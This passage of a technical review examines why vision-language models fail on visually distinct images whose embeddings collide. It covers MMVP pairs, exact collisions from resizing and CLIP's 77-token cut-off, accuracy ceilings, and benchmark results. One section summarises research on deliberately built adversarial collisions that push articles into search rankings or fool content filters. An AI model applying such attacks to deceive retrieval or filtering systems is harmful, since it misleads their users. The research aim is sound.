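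In one of their two cases from MMVP, the question was whether a cup was on a surface or on a hand, and the model wrongly answered "surface". Features for knitted gloves were active in the encoder, and the model attended to the hand. It answered correctly when the researchers changed "a hand" to "a hand with a mitten". They suggest that the model hadn't connected the gloves in the picture with the word "hand". This fits the argument in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) that a model can fail on a concept that its vision and language parts both represent if the concept is missing from its paired training data. But the new wording also hints at the answer, which may be why the model got it right. One could test this by asking the reworded question about the other image in the pair, where "hand with a mitten" should be wrong.

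The other case was a picture of an elderly person with a walker. The model answered "sitting", and features for chairs and sitting were active. When Lim and colleagues removed these features, the answer changed to "standing", which they count as correct. The encoder's output included a misleading cue, so making better use of that output wouldn't necessarily have helped.

The result depends on the label being right. MMVP's original key swapped the answers for the elderly-person pair. If this picture belongs to that pair and its label came from that key, the person was really sitting and the features were accurate. Removing evidence for one of two options would also tend to favour the other in any picture. These cases show how to test what caused a single error, but not how common each cause is.

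### Tests for each stage

Information can also fade within the encoder, before any pooling. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) trained probes on each of the 32 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's encoder to estimate the slant of a textured surface. The probes did best around layers 17 to 19 and worse in the final layers.

The table lists a test for each stage. The connector test uses a probe for the specific detail instead of measuring reconstruction error, because a large error could come from the reconstruction network. A failed probe does not prove that the detail is missing, since a better probe might find it.

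| Where detail can be lost | Test | Sign of a problem at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the encoder, such as in resizing | Compare the data the encoder receives for the two inputs | The data are identical, which makes the loss provable |
| Encoder layers | Train a probe on each layer | Accuracy peaks in a middle layer, then falls |
| Pooling | Train probes on the patch tokens and on the pooled embedding | Only the patch-token probe succeeds |
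| Matching score | Change the readout and keep the encoder frozen | Accuracy rises |
| Connector | Train probes on the vectors before and after it | Only the probe before the connector succeeds |
| Extraction by the language model | Train the language model on the task and keep the encoder frozen | Accuracy rises on new examples |
| Use of evidence in the answer | Probe the language model's layers when it answers wrongly, then increase attention to the relevant region | The evidence is present, and the change corrects the answer |

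## When does a collision prove that a system must fail?

A collision proves that a system must fail only if both inputs reach the system as exactly the same data. If the processing is deterministic, some readout can separate any two inputs whose data differ, so high similarity isn't enough. Exact collisions do occur, because shrinking an image can erase a visible difference and CLIP's text encoder ignores everything after the first 77 tokens of a caption. Mining generally finds near collisions, which can predict errors but can't prove that the system must fail.

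### Identical data

*Certified Interface Aliases* studies models that judge whether a step of reasoning about an image is correct. Suppose the step is "there are three marks in the picture", and one image has three marks while the other has two. If both images become identical data before they reach the model, the model cannot tell them apart, whatever its size or training. It accepts the step with the same probability for both, so its average accuracy on the two images is exactly one half.

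More reasoning can't raise the average because the model reasons from the same data for both images, so its final answer has the same probabilities for both. For the same reason, telling the model to look again, taking a majority vote over many attempts, or sending the same image twice can't raise it either. Only new information about the image can help, such as an enlarged crop from the original file.

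The proof requires all information about the image to pass through the data that the researchers compared. If a model also has a separate high-resolution input, the images must collide there too. The proof also requires the question, any other text and the decoding settings to be the same for both images. To check for a collision, the researchers computed a digital fingerprint of the image-processing software's full output for each image and required the two fingerprints to match.

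### Why nearly identical data prove nothing

The paper also gives a ceiling for pairs that don't collide exactly:

highest possible average accuracy = ½ (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the data distributions of the two images, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same data.

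For example, suppose a program crops each image at random, and two images differ only in one corner, which stays in 30% of the crops. TV is then 0.3 and the ceiling is 65%. A perfect model would be right whenever the corner is present and would have to guess otherwise, so its accuracy would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.65.

Without such randomness, a given image always produces the same data. TV is 0 if the two images' data are identical and 1 if they differ in any number, so the ceiling is 50% or 100%. Two different embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.999 have the same 100% ceiling as two with a similarity of 0.1.

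However, a ceiling of 100% is a weak guarantee. A rule that checks one differing number would separate a single pair but might be useless for every other pair. The theorem doesn't show that training will find a readout that works on new images. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a real system fails on near collisions. In some experiments, LLaVA-1.5 distinguished left from right at an average similarity of 0.995.

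Small differences can also survive many layers of processing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) tested prompts that called for the same translation or sum and differed only in a separator, such as an arrow or a colon. In three language models, the internal vectors at the separator differed at the first, middle and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance on the translation prompts was 0.69 at the first layer and 4.20 at the last. The experiment didn't include CLIP, but it suggests that exact collisions are more likely to arise before the input enters a network than inside it.

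If only some pairs in a test collide exactly, the ceiling for the whole test depends on their share, κ. The model averages one half on those pairs and at best 1 on the others:

κ × ½ + (1 − κ) × 1 = 1 − κ/2

With κ at 0.2, no model can average more than 90% accuracy. Expected pair accuracy can reach at most 85% for a model that samples its answers independently, which gets up to a quarter of the colliding pairs right, and 80% for a deterministic model, which gets none of them right. Conversely, if a model averages 95% on a large test, at most about 10% of the pairs can be exact collisions for that model.

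### How resizing can erase a difference

Most multimodal language models resize an image before encoding it. When a program shrinks an image, it calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones. If it halves the width by averaging neighbouring pixels, two pixels with brightness 100 and 100 become one pixel of 100, and so do two pixels of 120 and 80. A pattern of lighter and darker columns that is visible in the original can therefore vanish from the smaller image.

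Real resizing filters use more complicated weights, but the principle is the same. The programs in the study store these weights as whole numbers, so the researchers could calculate exactly which changes cancel out. Some always do, because the smaller image contains fewer numbers than the original. But the changed pixels must also stay within the brightness range of 0 to 255. When the common bicubic filter shrinks an image by a factor of 1.5, a pattern that doesn't touch the edge of the image would have to change some pixel by at least 5,700 levels to cancel exactly, which is impossible.

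The researchers added marks to images using patterns that do fit. In one pair, based on a picture from a mathematics test, a person can count three marks in one image and two in the other, but the images are identical after resizing. A proof requires the patterns to cancel exactly during resizing. In 72 attempts with rounded approximations, about 1% of the resized values still differed, so none of these pairs supported a proof.

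### Exact collisions in real image pipelines

The researchers checked 20 configurations, each combining a released model's image processor with a particular image size and the bicubic filter. Seventeen allow exact collisions of this kind, including configurations for CLIP, SigLIP and LLaVA-1.5. All 17 shrink the image by a whole-number factor, while the other three shrink it by 1.5 or 2.5. Four of the 20 differ from the processor's default settings, so those results don't apply to the model's normal use.

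The three negative results also cover only the patterns that the method searches, all of which cancel before rounding. Resizing rounds its results to whole numbers, so averages of 100.2 and 100.4 both become 100. Two different images could therefore still become identical in the three excluded configurations.

Next, the researchers built 45 pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisualPRM-8B, a model that scores steps of reasoning. All 45 collided exactly, and none of the 147 control attempts did. For 18 of the pairs, the researchers could compare the output scores that determine the model's answer. These scores were the same for both images in each pair, but differed in the 18 matching controls. The theorem already implies that the scores for colliding images will match, so the test mainly confirms that no information about the image reached the model by another route.

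You can't identify an exact collision from accuracy alone. In some controls, the researchers didn't shrink the images, so the marks reached the model. Its output scores differed between the two images, but its average accuracy was still between 49.75% and 50.28%. The model hardly used the evidence it received, as in many of the errors that Veikherman and colleagues studied.

A lack of improvement from more reasoning isn't a reliable sign either. On 1,280 ordinary benchmark items, telling Qwen2.5-VL to look again raised average accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and more reasoning didn't raise it. Providing an enlarged crop of the centre of the image lowered it by 2.1 points. The effects varied between items, though, and choosing the best action for each one would have raised accuracy by 5.8 points over accepting the model's first answer.

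New image data don't guarantee a correct answer even when they are necessary. Across 80 exactly colliding pairs, the enlarged crop improved accuracy on 13, worsened it on 7 and made no difference on 60. The program always enlarged the centre, whatever the question, so a crop chosen to show the relevant detail might have helped more often.

The paper doesn't measure how often resizing causes errors on natural images. Exact collisions are probably rare, since two ordinary photographs are very unlikely to differ only in a pattern that resizing cancels. None of the 200 benchmark images had an original size that the processor would shrink by a whole-number factor. After the researchers resized them to suit the method, 48 could carry the marks at the standard contrast, and the marks were clearly legible in only 8. JPEG compression before an image reaches the model can also break the match, and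 a model that receives images at their original size isn't affected.

Shrinking a natural image will more often blur a small detail than remove every trace of it, so the proof won't apply even if the detail becomes unreadable. Cropping could cause exact collisions more easily, because any two images that differ only in the parts cut off become identical. The three pipelines in the main experiment kept the whole image.

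### Captions longer than 77 tokens

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, and everything after that is lost. If two captions differ only beyond this point, the encoder receives the same tokens for both and produces the same token vectors and pooled embedding. For example, a long description of a kitchen could end with "the door is open" or "the door is closed", and CLIP would encode both versions identically.

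This is why, in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues found that CLIP gave the real and altered captions the same score in 43% of their pairs. The captions averaged 150 words. With κ at 0.43, no readout of CLIP's output could choose the real caption more than 78.5% of the time on average.

Other models can use the differences that CLIP misses. Li and colleagues trained a small scoring layer on Qwen3-VL with 15,000 caption pairs that CLIP scored almost or exactly alike, often because of the cut-off. On five categories of a benchmark of better and worse answers, the layer chose the better answer 59.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A layer trained on the 15,000 pairs with the largest drops in CLIP score reached 60.3%.

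The proof also covers image generators that receive text only through CLIP, such as Stable Diffusion 1 and SDXL, provided that the software cuts off long prompts. Given the same random noise, two prompts that differ only after the cut-off should produce the same image. SDXL's second text encoder has the same limit, so it doesn't help. A generator that also uses T5 can avoid the problem if T5 receives more of the prompt than CLIP does.

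The 43% figure is high because of how the dataset was made. Two people who describe pictures independently will almost never write the same first 77 tokens. The cut-off can't explain MultiMon's collisions, since its corpora consist of short sentences. The cut-off is more likely to matter when someone edits the end of a long prompt, or when a benchmark compares long captions with altered copies.

### Collisions built on purpose

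Researchers can also build near collisions by changing an input until its embedding nearly matches that of a chosen target. A collision built this way shows that a match is possible, but not that anyone would come across it by accident. Mining gives some idea of what users might encounter, because it searches texts and images that already exist.

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) built texts that language models judged similar to unrelated ones. They tested models based on BERT and RoBERTa on four tasks. For document search, they added such sentences to articles that the model had ranked between 900th and 1,000th for a query. This moved 49.9% of the articles into the top ten when the sentences could be nonsense, but only 12.3% when they had to read fluently. Collisions don't always require gibberish, though. On one test of recognising paraphrases, fluent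 texts succeeded 98.6% of the time.

*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) describes something similar with images. The experiments used ImageBind, a model that contains a version of CLIP. Changes too small to notice gave an image almost the same embedding as an unrelated one, and ImageBind then classified the two alike. The encoder reduces 150,528 pixel values to 1,024 numbers, so an image can change in many ways with almost no effect on its embedding. A tiny change in a few other directions has a large effect, and the method uses those directions.

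Salman and colleagues argue that such a match carries over to every system built on the embedding. This is plausible for systems that use only the pooled embedding, but less certain for models like LLaVA that receive patch tokens. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) then matched images to texts in *Unaligning Everything* and succeeded with every pair they tried. This means that a match existed close to every image they tested, but it isn't an estimate of how often unaltered images collide.

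The images don't need recognisable content. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) began with blank white images and changed about 0.3% of their values to match short descriptions such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". A person would see only scattered coloured dots, but in OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, 94.1% of the images were closer to their target description than to any of 999 others. Their average similarity to the target was 0.331, compared with 0.267 for real photographs of the same subjects. Changing the same number of values at random had almost no effect. Matching the embedding of a particular photograph was much harder than matching a text, so the result is less relevant to collisions between two images.

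Collisions built for one model often fail on others. The table shows how often they worked on another model. The BERT results are for nonsense texts on a paraphrase test.

| Built for | Success on that model | Also tested on | Success there |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.8% | BERT, trained with a different random seed | 64.5% |
| BERT | 97.8% | RoBERTa | 0% |
| OpenCLIP, 16-pixel patches | 93.9% | OpenCLIP, 32-pixel patches | 1.1% |
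| OpenCLIP, 16-pixel patches | 93.9% | DINOv3 | 0.6% |
| DINOv3 | 85.5% | OpenCLIP, 16-pixel patches | 0.2% |

Collisions transferred substantially only between the two BERT models, which share the same pretrained network, as Tong and colleagues' argument about shared components would suggest. But a built collision mostly exploits the details of one network, whereas some mined patterns are more general, such as negation, which caused collisions in both CLIP and T5. Gupta and colleagues also found that mild compression or a small crop usually broke the match, so their images would probably stop matching after ordinary handling.

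Salman and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that even the largest dataset covers only a tiny part of the space of possible images. A model can therefore do well on every benchmark and still have undiscovered collisions. This is a serious concern for a search engine or content filter that someone may try to deceive. It matters less for predicting everyday errors, because most of that space consists of images no camera would produce.

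## Do the mined pairs still defeat recent systems?

Newer multimodal language models get most of MMVP's pairs right. GPT-4V had a pair accuracy of 38.7% in late 2023, while *AMVICC* (Basappa, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports 84.18% for Meta's Llama 3.2 90B. Counting and position still cause many errors, both in these models and in image generators. Such errors have become harder to trace to CLIP, because many current systems use other encoders, train their encoders further or have no pretrained encoder.

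### MMVP scores for models from 2024 and 2025

Basappa and colleagues gave MMVP's 300 questions to 11 multimodal language models from 2024 and 2025 and had GPT-4 mark the answers. They also rewrote each question as a prompt, such as "dog in grass looking to the right", for three image generators. People judged the images, and a generator passed a pair only if both images showed the required detail.

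The published averages weight the nine visual patterns equally, although one has 7 pairs and another has 35. The last column of the table, calculated from the published results, weights all 150 pairs equally.

| System | Published pair accuracy | All pairs counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| **Language models** | | |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.18% | 85.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.41% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 70.95% | 71.3% |
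| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.42% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69.32% | 69.3% |
| Grok 4 | 39.67% | 44.0% |
| **Image generators** | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 83.08% | 83.3% |
| DALL-E 3 | 59.35% | 59.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 35.04% | 34.7% |

Llama 3.2 answered 92.3% of the individual questions correctly, close to the 95.7% that people scored in the original study. All 11 language models scored above 25%, the expected score for a model that cannot see the images.

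Grok 4's errors on the 15 orientation pairs are odd. It answered 12 of the 30 questions correctly, and 10 of those answers belong to the five pairs it got entirely right. It must therefore have been wrong about both images in eight of the other ten pairs, while a blind model would be expected to do that in four at most. Grok 4 may have told many of these images apart but reversed the direction. Or GPT-4 may have marked some answers incorrectly, since nobody checked its marking against a person's.

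### Could the models have memorised the answers?

MMVP has been public since January 2024, so newer models may have seen its images and answers in training. Memorisation could partly explain why Llama 3.2, released in 2024, outscored Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it can't have helped all newer models equally, because Grok 4 came out in 2025 and scored lowest.

There are simple ways to check whether a model has memorised the answers. If a picture of a dog facing left is mirrored, the correct answer changes to "right", but a model that has memorised the original answer may still answer "left". Another check uses the errors in MMVP's original answer key, which swapped the answers about the elephants' tusks. A model that gives the swapped answers but gets similar questions about new pictures right has probably seen the key.

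Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) notes that the official rule counts a pair only if both answers are correct, but some studies just report "accuracy". *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists MMVP accuracies between 51.5% and 69.4% for several ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A score of 51.5% would be hardly better than guessing if it counted individual questions, but about twice the score expected from guessing if it counted pairs.

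Basappa and colleagues' results for the larger Qwen2.5-VL 72B work out at 64% of pairs and 80% of individual questions correct, so they don't settle which measure was used. The methods all started from the same 7B model, so the 18-point spread must come mostly from the later training, whichever measure was used. The studies also mark MMVP answers differently. *ESC* (2026) uses fixed rules, while Basappa and colleagues used GPT-4.

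### Which patterns fail in both directions

The table gives the average pair accuracy for each pattern, calculated from the results for the individual systems.

| Pattern | Pairs | 11 language models | 3 image generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 16 | 52% | 50% |
| Orientation | 15 | 55% | 51% |
| Counting | 12 | 56% | 47% |
| Viewpoint | 9 | 59% | 78% |
| State | 27 | 63% | 57% |
| Written text | 7 | 68% | 38% |
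| Structure | 15 | 69% | 73% |
| Colour | 14 | 75% | 81% |
| Presence of features | 35 | 80% | 57% |

Basappa and colleagues treat a pair accuracy below 70% as a failure. By that rule, 10 of the 11 language models and all three generators fail at counting. Ten language models and two generators fail at position.

On written text, by contrast, all three generators fail but only three of the language models do. This makes sense because a reader can often recognise a word from a few clear letters, while a generator has to draw every letter. But there are only seven text pairs, so a single pair can make the difference between passing (five right, 71%) and failing (four right, 57%).

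Generators also did much worse than language models at handling whether a feature is present. They often failed to leave something out, especially when the prompt contained "no" or "without". For example, none of the three generators could draw a computer keyboard with the Z key hidden. This requires covering the key with something or choosing a camera angle that conceals it, without being told to do either.

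Across the nine patterns, the two columns correlate at only 0.34. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.42 to 0.82, which is consistent with a strong link or none. Excluding the written-text pattern raises the correlation to 0.49. The evidence for shared difficulty therefore comes from a few patterns, such as counting and position.

The prompts may have caused some of the generators' errors. Four of the paper's authors wrote them by hand, and turning a question into a prompt can make the task harder or easier. To test this, Basappa and colleagues had GPT-5 reword 40 prompts for DALL-E 3, which didn't improve the results. They also ran the original 40 three times, and pair accuracy was 80%, 70% and 80%. When they left out the required detail and asked only for the general scene, every image was right, so DALL-E 3's errors came from the detail. But these 40 prompts were easier than the full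 set, where DALL-E 3's pair accuracy was 59%, so rewording might still matter for the harder ones.

### What a shared failure can prove

Even if language models and generators both fail at counting, these results can't establish that a shared encoder is the cause. The generators received written prompts, which go through a text encoder, and never received the colliding images. Two photographs can collide in CLIP's image encoder while the matching prompts are far apart in its text encoder. Basappa and colleagues didn't measure how similar the prompts were in any text encoder.

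Seven of the 14 systems are also closed. Basappa and colleagues could not inspect DALL-E 3's internals, for example, and had to rely on what OpenAI published about it. When two systems with unknown encoders fail at the same task, the cause could be a shared encoder, similar gaps in their training data, or the difficulty of the task. The experiments in which small generators struggled to draw a given number of spheres support the last two explanations for counting failures.

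Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 13 of the 16 position pairs right, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large got two. A generator that ignored the required position would be expected to get at most four right, so Stable Diffusion's score is consistent with the prompt's spatial detail having almost no effect. Gemini's score shows that the prompts were worded clearly enough.

A stricter test would compare individual pairs instead of averages. Each prompt comes from one MMVP question, so one could check whether language models and generators fail on the same pairs. If they do, one would still have to rule out that those pairs are simply hard.

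### Evidence from the models of 2026

The models in *AMVICC* are well behind the best models of late 2026. *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a test of visual perception, includes some newer models. It doesn't use mined pairs, so it can only show whether the same kinds of detail are still difficult.

| Task | Qwen3-VL 235B | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.4 | 10.7 | 27.5 |
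| Mirror perception | 39.1 | 50.0 | 79.7 |
| Colour perception | 30.1 | 37.2 | 65.4 |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three tasks, but counting scores remained far below the others. Scores aren't strictly comparable across tasks, since one task may have harder pictures. Still, the order resembles MMVP's, where colour was also easier than counting.

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (July 2026) tests multimodal language models and image generators on tasks chosen to expose their weaknesses. GPT-5.5 scored 13 to 19 points higher than GPT-5 in each of three broad groups of tasks. Its lowest group score was 55.8%. Results on both benchmarks suggest that systems are improving quickly but still make some simple visual errors.

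### Which encoders current systems use

The case for mining CLIP was strongest when many systems contained the same frozen encoder. According to the survey *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), image encoders trained with CLIP's objective are still the most common choice, but many later models use SigLIP. SigLIP's loss classifies each image-caption pair separately as matching or not, while CLIP's loss scores each caption relative to the others in the batch.

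*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* uses a SigLIP 2 encoder with 27 layers and about 400 million parameters, a size it describes as typical of recent advanced models. It trains the encoder along with the language model. Other projects freeze the encoder, as *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* does in all 210 of its combinations.

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) notes that developers of multimodal language models often freeze their encoders, and that experiments have given conflicting results on whether this is better. The model it describes embeds text, images and other inputs. Its developers found that training Gemma 4's image encoder further greatly improved the model's results on multimodal tasks.

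Further training can remove collisions or create new ones, so an evaluator should mine the encoder inside the released model instead of the public original. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model.

Some systems combine encoders. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) compares models that use SigLIP alone with models that use both SigLIP and DINOv2. On tests where a model must locate a described object, models with a large SigLIP averaged 44.3 and models with both encoders averaged 53.6, at the same image resolution. But the combination also gave the language model twice as many visual tokens, and SigLIP alone reached 52.8 at a higher resolution, so most of the gain may have come from the extra tokens and not from DINOv2.

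In a combined system, a pair has to collide in every encoder. Suppose that a system joins one embedding from CLIP and one from DINOv2 end to end, each scaled to length 1. The cosine similarity of the joined vectors is the average of the two separate similarities:

joint similarity = ½ (CLIP similarity + DINOv2 similarity)

Every pair that met MMVP's mining rule has a DINOv2 similarity below 0.6, so its joint similarity is below 0.8 even if its CLIP similarity is 1, which is too low to count as a collision at the 0.95 threshold. A real system usually receives patch tokens, so this calculation only shows why the old pairs are a poor guide to such a system.

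The premise fails for a model without a pretrained encoder, such as Gemma 4 12B Unified, because there are no encoder embeddings to mine. But removing the encoder does not guarantee better vision. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compared this model with Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has an encoder, by measuring how much the image helped each model predict an accompanying text. When each model used about 260 visual tokens, the one with the encoder gained 0.20 nats more from the image (a nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits). The encoder may have helped, but the two models also differ in size and design.

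Image generation is changing in the same way. Luma AI's Uni-1 processes text and images as one sequence in a single network, according to the newsletter *GPT-5.4 Pro challenges Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. For a system like this, a list mined from CLIP's text encoder would be useful at best for choosing which kinds of prompt to try.

Systems with different encoders can still share errors if those encoders learned in similar ways. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) found that recent variants of CLIP still favour the centre of the image, even those that handle fine detail better. A mined pattern such as "misses small objects near the edge" could therefore apply to a whole family of encoders even when particular pairs don't.

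### Newer encoders on the pairs mined from CLIP

MMVP-VLM tests how other encoders handle CLIP's collisions by having them match images to short descriptions. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports results from November 2026 for six encoders, before and after retraining them to represent more detail. Guessing would get about 34 of the 135 pairs right.

| Encoder | Pairs right before | Pairs right after |
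|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L, 224 pixels | 26 | 37 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L, 336 pixels | 27 | 40 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L | 32 | 43 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H | 34 | 46 |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | 51 | 56 |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | 50 | 52 |

The best result is 56 pairs, or 41.5%, so even the retrained SigLIP fails on most of the pairs.

The retraining connects the encoder to an image generator that reconstructs each picture from the encoder's output. If the output lacks a detail, the reconstruction is worse, so the encoder is trained to include it. The new method also compares reconstructions. Given the same noisy picture, the generator should respond similarly to the features of the original and an altered copy, and differently to the features of another image.

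Simply adding a reconstruction loss to a contrastive one worked badly. In 86.3% of training steps, the two losses pushed the embedding in conflicting directions. The paper explains this with a simplified model in which an embedding of length 1 has three independent parts. One separates categories, one represents fine detail, and the third is noise. Their shares of the squared length must satisfy

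α_category + α_detail + α_noise = 1

Under the paper's assumptions, the contrastive loss favours giving detail a smaller share of the embedding than the reconstruction loss does. Real embeddings may not divide so neatly, but the model suggests one reason why an encoder trained to match captions may keep giving similar embeddings to inputs that differ in detail.

The gains also differ between patterns. With only 15 pairs per pattern, one pair changes a score by 6.67 points, and *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting single-run scores for individual patterns. The six encoders together give 90 attempts per pattern, which reduces the noise, though the attempts share the same 15 pairs. Retraining raised the number of correct attempts from 46 to 65 for colour and from 12 to 13 for orientation, while position stayed at 14. Retraining therefore seems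 to have done little for orientation and position, two of the patterns that remain hardest for multimodal language models.

Another way to repair CLIP is to make its embeddings more like DINOv2's. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) did this for three versions of CLIP and raised their MMVP-VLM scores by 2.97, 2.96 and 2.22 points, which is only three or four more pairs each. The improvement is smaller than one might expect, since the mined images were chosen partly because DINOv2's embeddings separate them. But an encoder can separate two images and still fail to match them to the right descriptions.

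SigLIP's lead over OpenAI's CLIP is hard to interpret because the pairs were selected to collide in OpenAI's model. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a test without that selection, in which encoders chose between a person's caption for an image and the same caption with one detail changed. On that test, OpenAI's CLIP scored higher than SigLIP.

| Changed detail | OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/16 | SigLIP base |
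|---|---|---|
| Object | 95.5% | 46.6% |
| Colour | 82.7% | 47.7% |
| Number | 66.5% | 49.3% |

SigLIP 2 did better than SigLIP but still trailed CLIP. The paper suggests that CLIP benefits from a training loss that scores captions against one another. But SigLIP is good at classifying images, so it is surprising that it would do no better than guessing when the caption names the wrong object. A problem with the test's set-up could also explain the result. A higher MMVP-VLM score doesn't establish that an encoder has fewer collisions in general.

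A better encoder can improve the system built on it, but the evidence so far shows a modest effect. *un²CLIP* (2025) retrained CLIP using an image generator. *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation* (2026) lists an MMVP score of 31.3% for a LLaVA-type model with the retrained encoder, compared with the 24.7% originally reported for LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues reached the same 31.3% with LLaVA-1.5's original encoder by changing only the method of selecting output words.

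### New pairs for new encoders

Pairs mined from an older encoder can't show which other images collide in a new one. Even if SigLIP 2 separates every pair in MMVP, it may still give thousands of other pairs similar embeddings, and finding them requires a new search.

Some recent projects have built new pairs for other purposes. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) introduced VS-Bench, a set of similar images with different correct answers, to test whether models actually re-examine an image when their output includes a claim to do so. The models tested include Qwen3-VL with up to 235 billion parameters. The pairs have an average similarity of 0.95, still measured with CLIP, and an average structural similarity of 0.86, where identical images score 1. VS-Bench therefore covers small changes to otherwise similar pictures, which MMVP's DINOv2 threshold tends to exclude.

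Yang and colleagues also used CLIP for the new pairs in their jigsaw training. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* comes closer to mining a current encoder, since it selected similar charts and diagrams with Qwen3-VL-Embedding. But it used the pairs to train a model and did not test whether they predict errors in other systems with a related encoder.

To test whether a shared encoder causes the errors, one could mine SigLIP 2 for collisions and write questions about the colliding pairs, along with similar questions about control pairs that it embeds far apart. The questions would go to models that use a frozen SigLIP 2, models that trained it further, and models without it. If the shared encoder is the cause, the colliding pairs should be hardest for the models with the frozen encoder, and the gap between colliding and control pairs should be smaller for the other two groups.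 Using new, unpublished photographs would ensure that the models had not already seen the answers.
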